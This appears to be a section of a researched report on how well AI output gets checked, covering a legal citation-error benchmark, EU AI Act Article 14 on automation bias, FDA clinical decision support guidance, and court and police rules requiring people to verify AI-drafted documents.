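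Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well AI agents can find citation errors in legal writing. They collected 1,300 legal excerpts, most from real court briefs, and planted errors in half of them. The errors included nonexistent cases, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false accounts of what a court had decided. GPT-5 found 58% of the errors without tools and 84% when it could search legal databases and the web.

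| Agent | Errors found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |

About a quarter of the citations in the full set were wrong. If only one in 40 were wrong and false alarms stayed as frequent, about 20% of Claude Code's flags would be right and about 5% of GPT-5's. At 5%, a checker would raise 19 false alarms for every real error it caught, which would make it little use to a judge's clerk. These estimates are crude, and both companies have released stronger models since.

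Some false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 genuine citations that did not turn up in a search of CourtListener, a free database of American judgments. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Unless a database is nearly complete, a failed search is not strong evidence that a citation was invented. CanLII, Canada's free legal database, is generally nearly complete for cases since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that checking a citation takes only a simple search there.

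Many claims have a record that settles only part of them, and some have none:

| Claim | Record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Methotrexate 15 mg once a week" | The prescription | Whether the patient takes it as prescribed |
| "The contract is worth $34 million" | The public contract database | Whether the hospital needs the contract |
| "*R v J* supports the prosecution" | A case-law database | For a real case, whether it supports the argument |
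| "No masses found" | A recording of the visit, if anyone kept it | What the doctor found but did not say aloud |
| "The blood test merely hinted at liver irritation" | The laboratory result | Whether "merely" is fair |

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes the third point at length. A real case may come from the wrong jurisdiction, or a later court may have overruled it. Deciding whether the case supports a claim takes legal judgement. A second model can produce an opinion on that, but it can't supply a record to check the claim against.

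Checking claims one by one also misses omissions, because a missing fact produces no claim to look up. To find the missing blood test, someone would have to decide which facts in the patient's record are important, and a checker would have to search the summary for each one.

### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. It covers high-risk systems, which include systems for certain uses in areas such as policing, justice and public benefits, as well as AI in many medical devices. The supplier must provide such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to stay aware of this tendency, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard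 or override it.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, so nobody can yet measure the article's effect. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that stand-alone high-risk systems now have to comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws from 2 August 2028.

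When it does apply, Article 14 will require that people be able to oversee the system, but not that a doctor compare a particular dose with the record. A supplier might comply by providing training and a clear display, yet the doctors in the Qazi trial followed planted errors after 20 hours of training. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, though it does not guarantee them the time.

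### What American regulators ask of clinical software

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four criteria, the fourth of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it (wording quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*).

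To meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, how the developer built and tested it, and its known limitations. The output should also flag missing or unusual data and show the patient-specific facts behind the recommendation, according to a summary by the CITI Program, a training organisation. A referral tool that followed this advice would show the specialist that the blood test file had not opened.

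The FDA also discusses automation bias. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendations. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the guidance covers only tools for health professionals, and that the FDA has not defined which decisions count as "time-critical". A doctor with ten minutes per patient may have little more time for this review than an emergency doctor.

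If software fails a criterion, the FDA can regulate it as a medical device, but the failure does not make it illegal. Like Article 14, the exemption depends on whether a clinician could review the basis for the software's recommendations, so a company can qualify without showing that clinicians actually do so.

For language models, it is also unclear what counts as "the basis". In the trial described earlier, the model's reasoning did not help radiologists reject its wrong diagnoses, so a checkable quotation from the patient's record would be a more useful basis.

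### What courts and police rules require

Courts have made the person who signs a document responsible for checking it. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, the High Court in London ruled in June 2025 that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. American courts have fined lawyers and dismissed cases over invented citations, and some require parties to disclose that they used AI, as Liu and colleagues report. In February 2025, a federal court in Indiana justified a heavier penalty by finding that lighter ones had not deterred lawyers from submitting invented citations.

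Checking citations is harder for people who represent themselves, because many cannot afford a commercial legal database. Liu and colleagues argue that courts should teach them how to check citations and that governments should make case law free to search. Otherwise, a court may penalise someone for not doing a check they had no practical way to do.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to disclose in a report that they used generative AI to write it. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true. The police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. Researchers could therefore compare drafts with signed reports, and with body-camera footage where it exists, to count how many errors officers corrected, which a signature alone would not show.

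### Whether a duty to check produces checking

Researchers do not yet seem to have tested directly whether requiring people to check AI output reduces errors, and the available evidence is not encouraging. Liu and colleagues found that the yearly number of court filings with invented citations was still rising despite the penalties. Lawyers who had failed to check often told the court they lacked time. The Crown Prosecution Service required a person to check any AI output, yet ten months after the *Ayinde* ruling, two of its lawyers failed to notice that the case *R v J* was invented.

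The number of bad filings can rise even if the duty to check and its penalties prevent some of them, because more people now draft with AI and models cite more cases per document than they used to. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues with 92 drafting requests, 6.6% of GPT-5.1's citations were false, compared with 1.2% for the best version of GPT-4o from 2024.

Small fines may be too weak to make lawyers check their briefs. If 5% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case and courts catch half of them, the $2,500 fine from *Shahid v. Esaam* averages $62.50 per unchecked brief, which is less than many lawyers charge for an hour. Damage to a lawyer's reputation could cost far more, but it deters only lawyers who expect to be caught.

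The closest evidence from daily work comes from Penda Health, where clinicians had to acknowledge AI Consult's red warnings. They left many of them unresolved until managers coached the staff and fixed delays in the software. Some of the early warnings had not displayed in time, so these results don't show how well the requirement to acknowledge them works on its own. A clinician can also clear a warning by accepting the model's advice without checking whether it is right.
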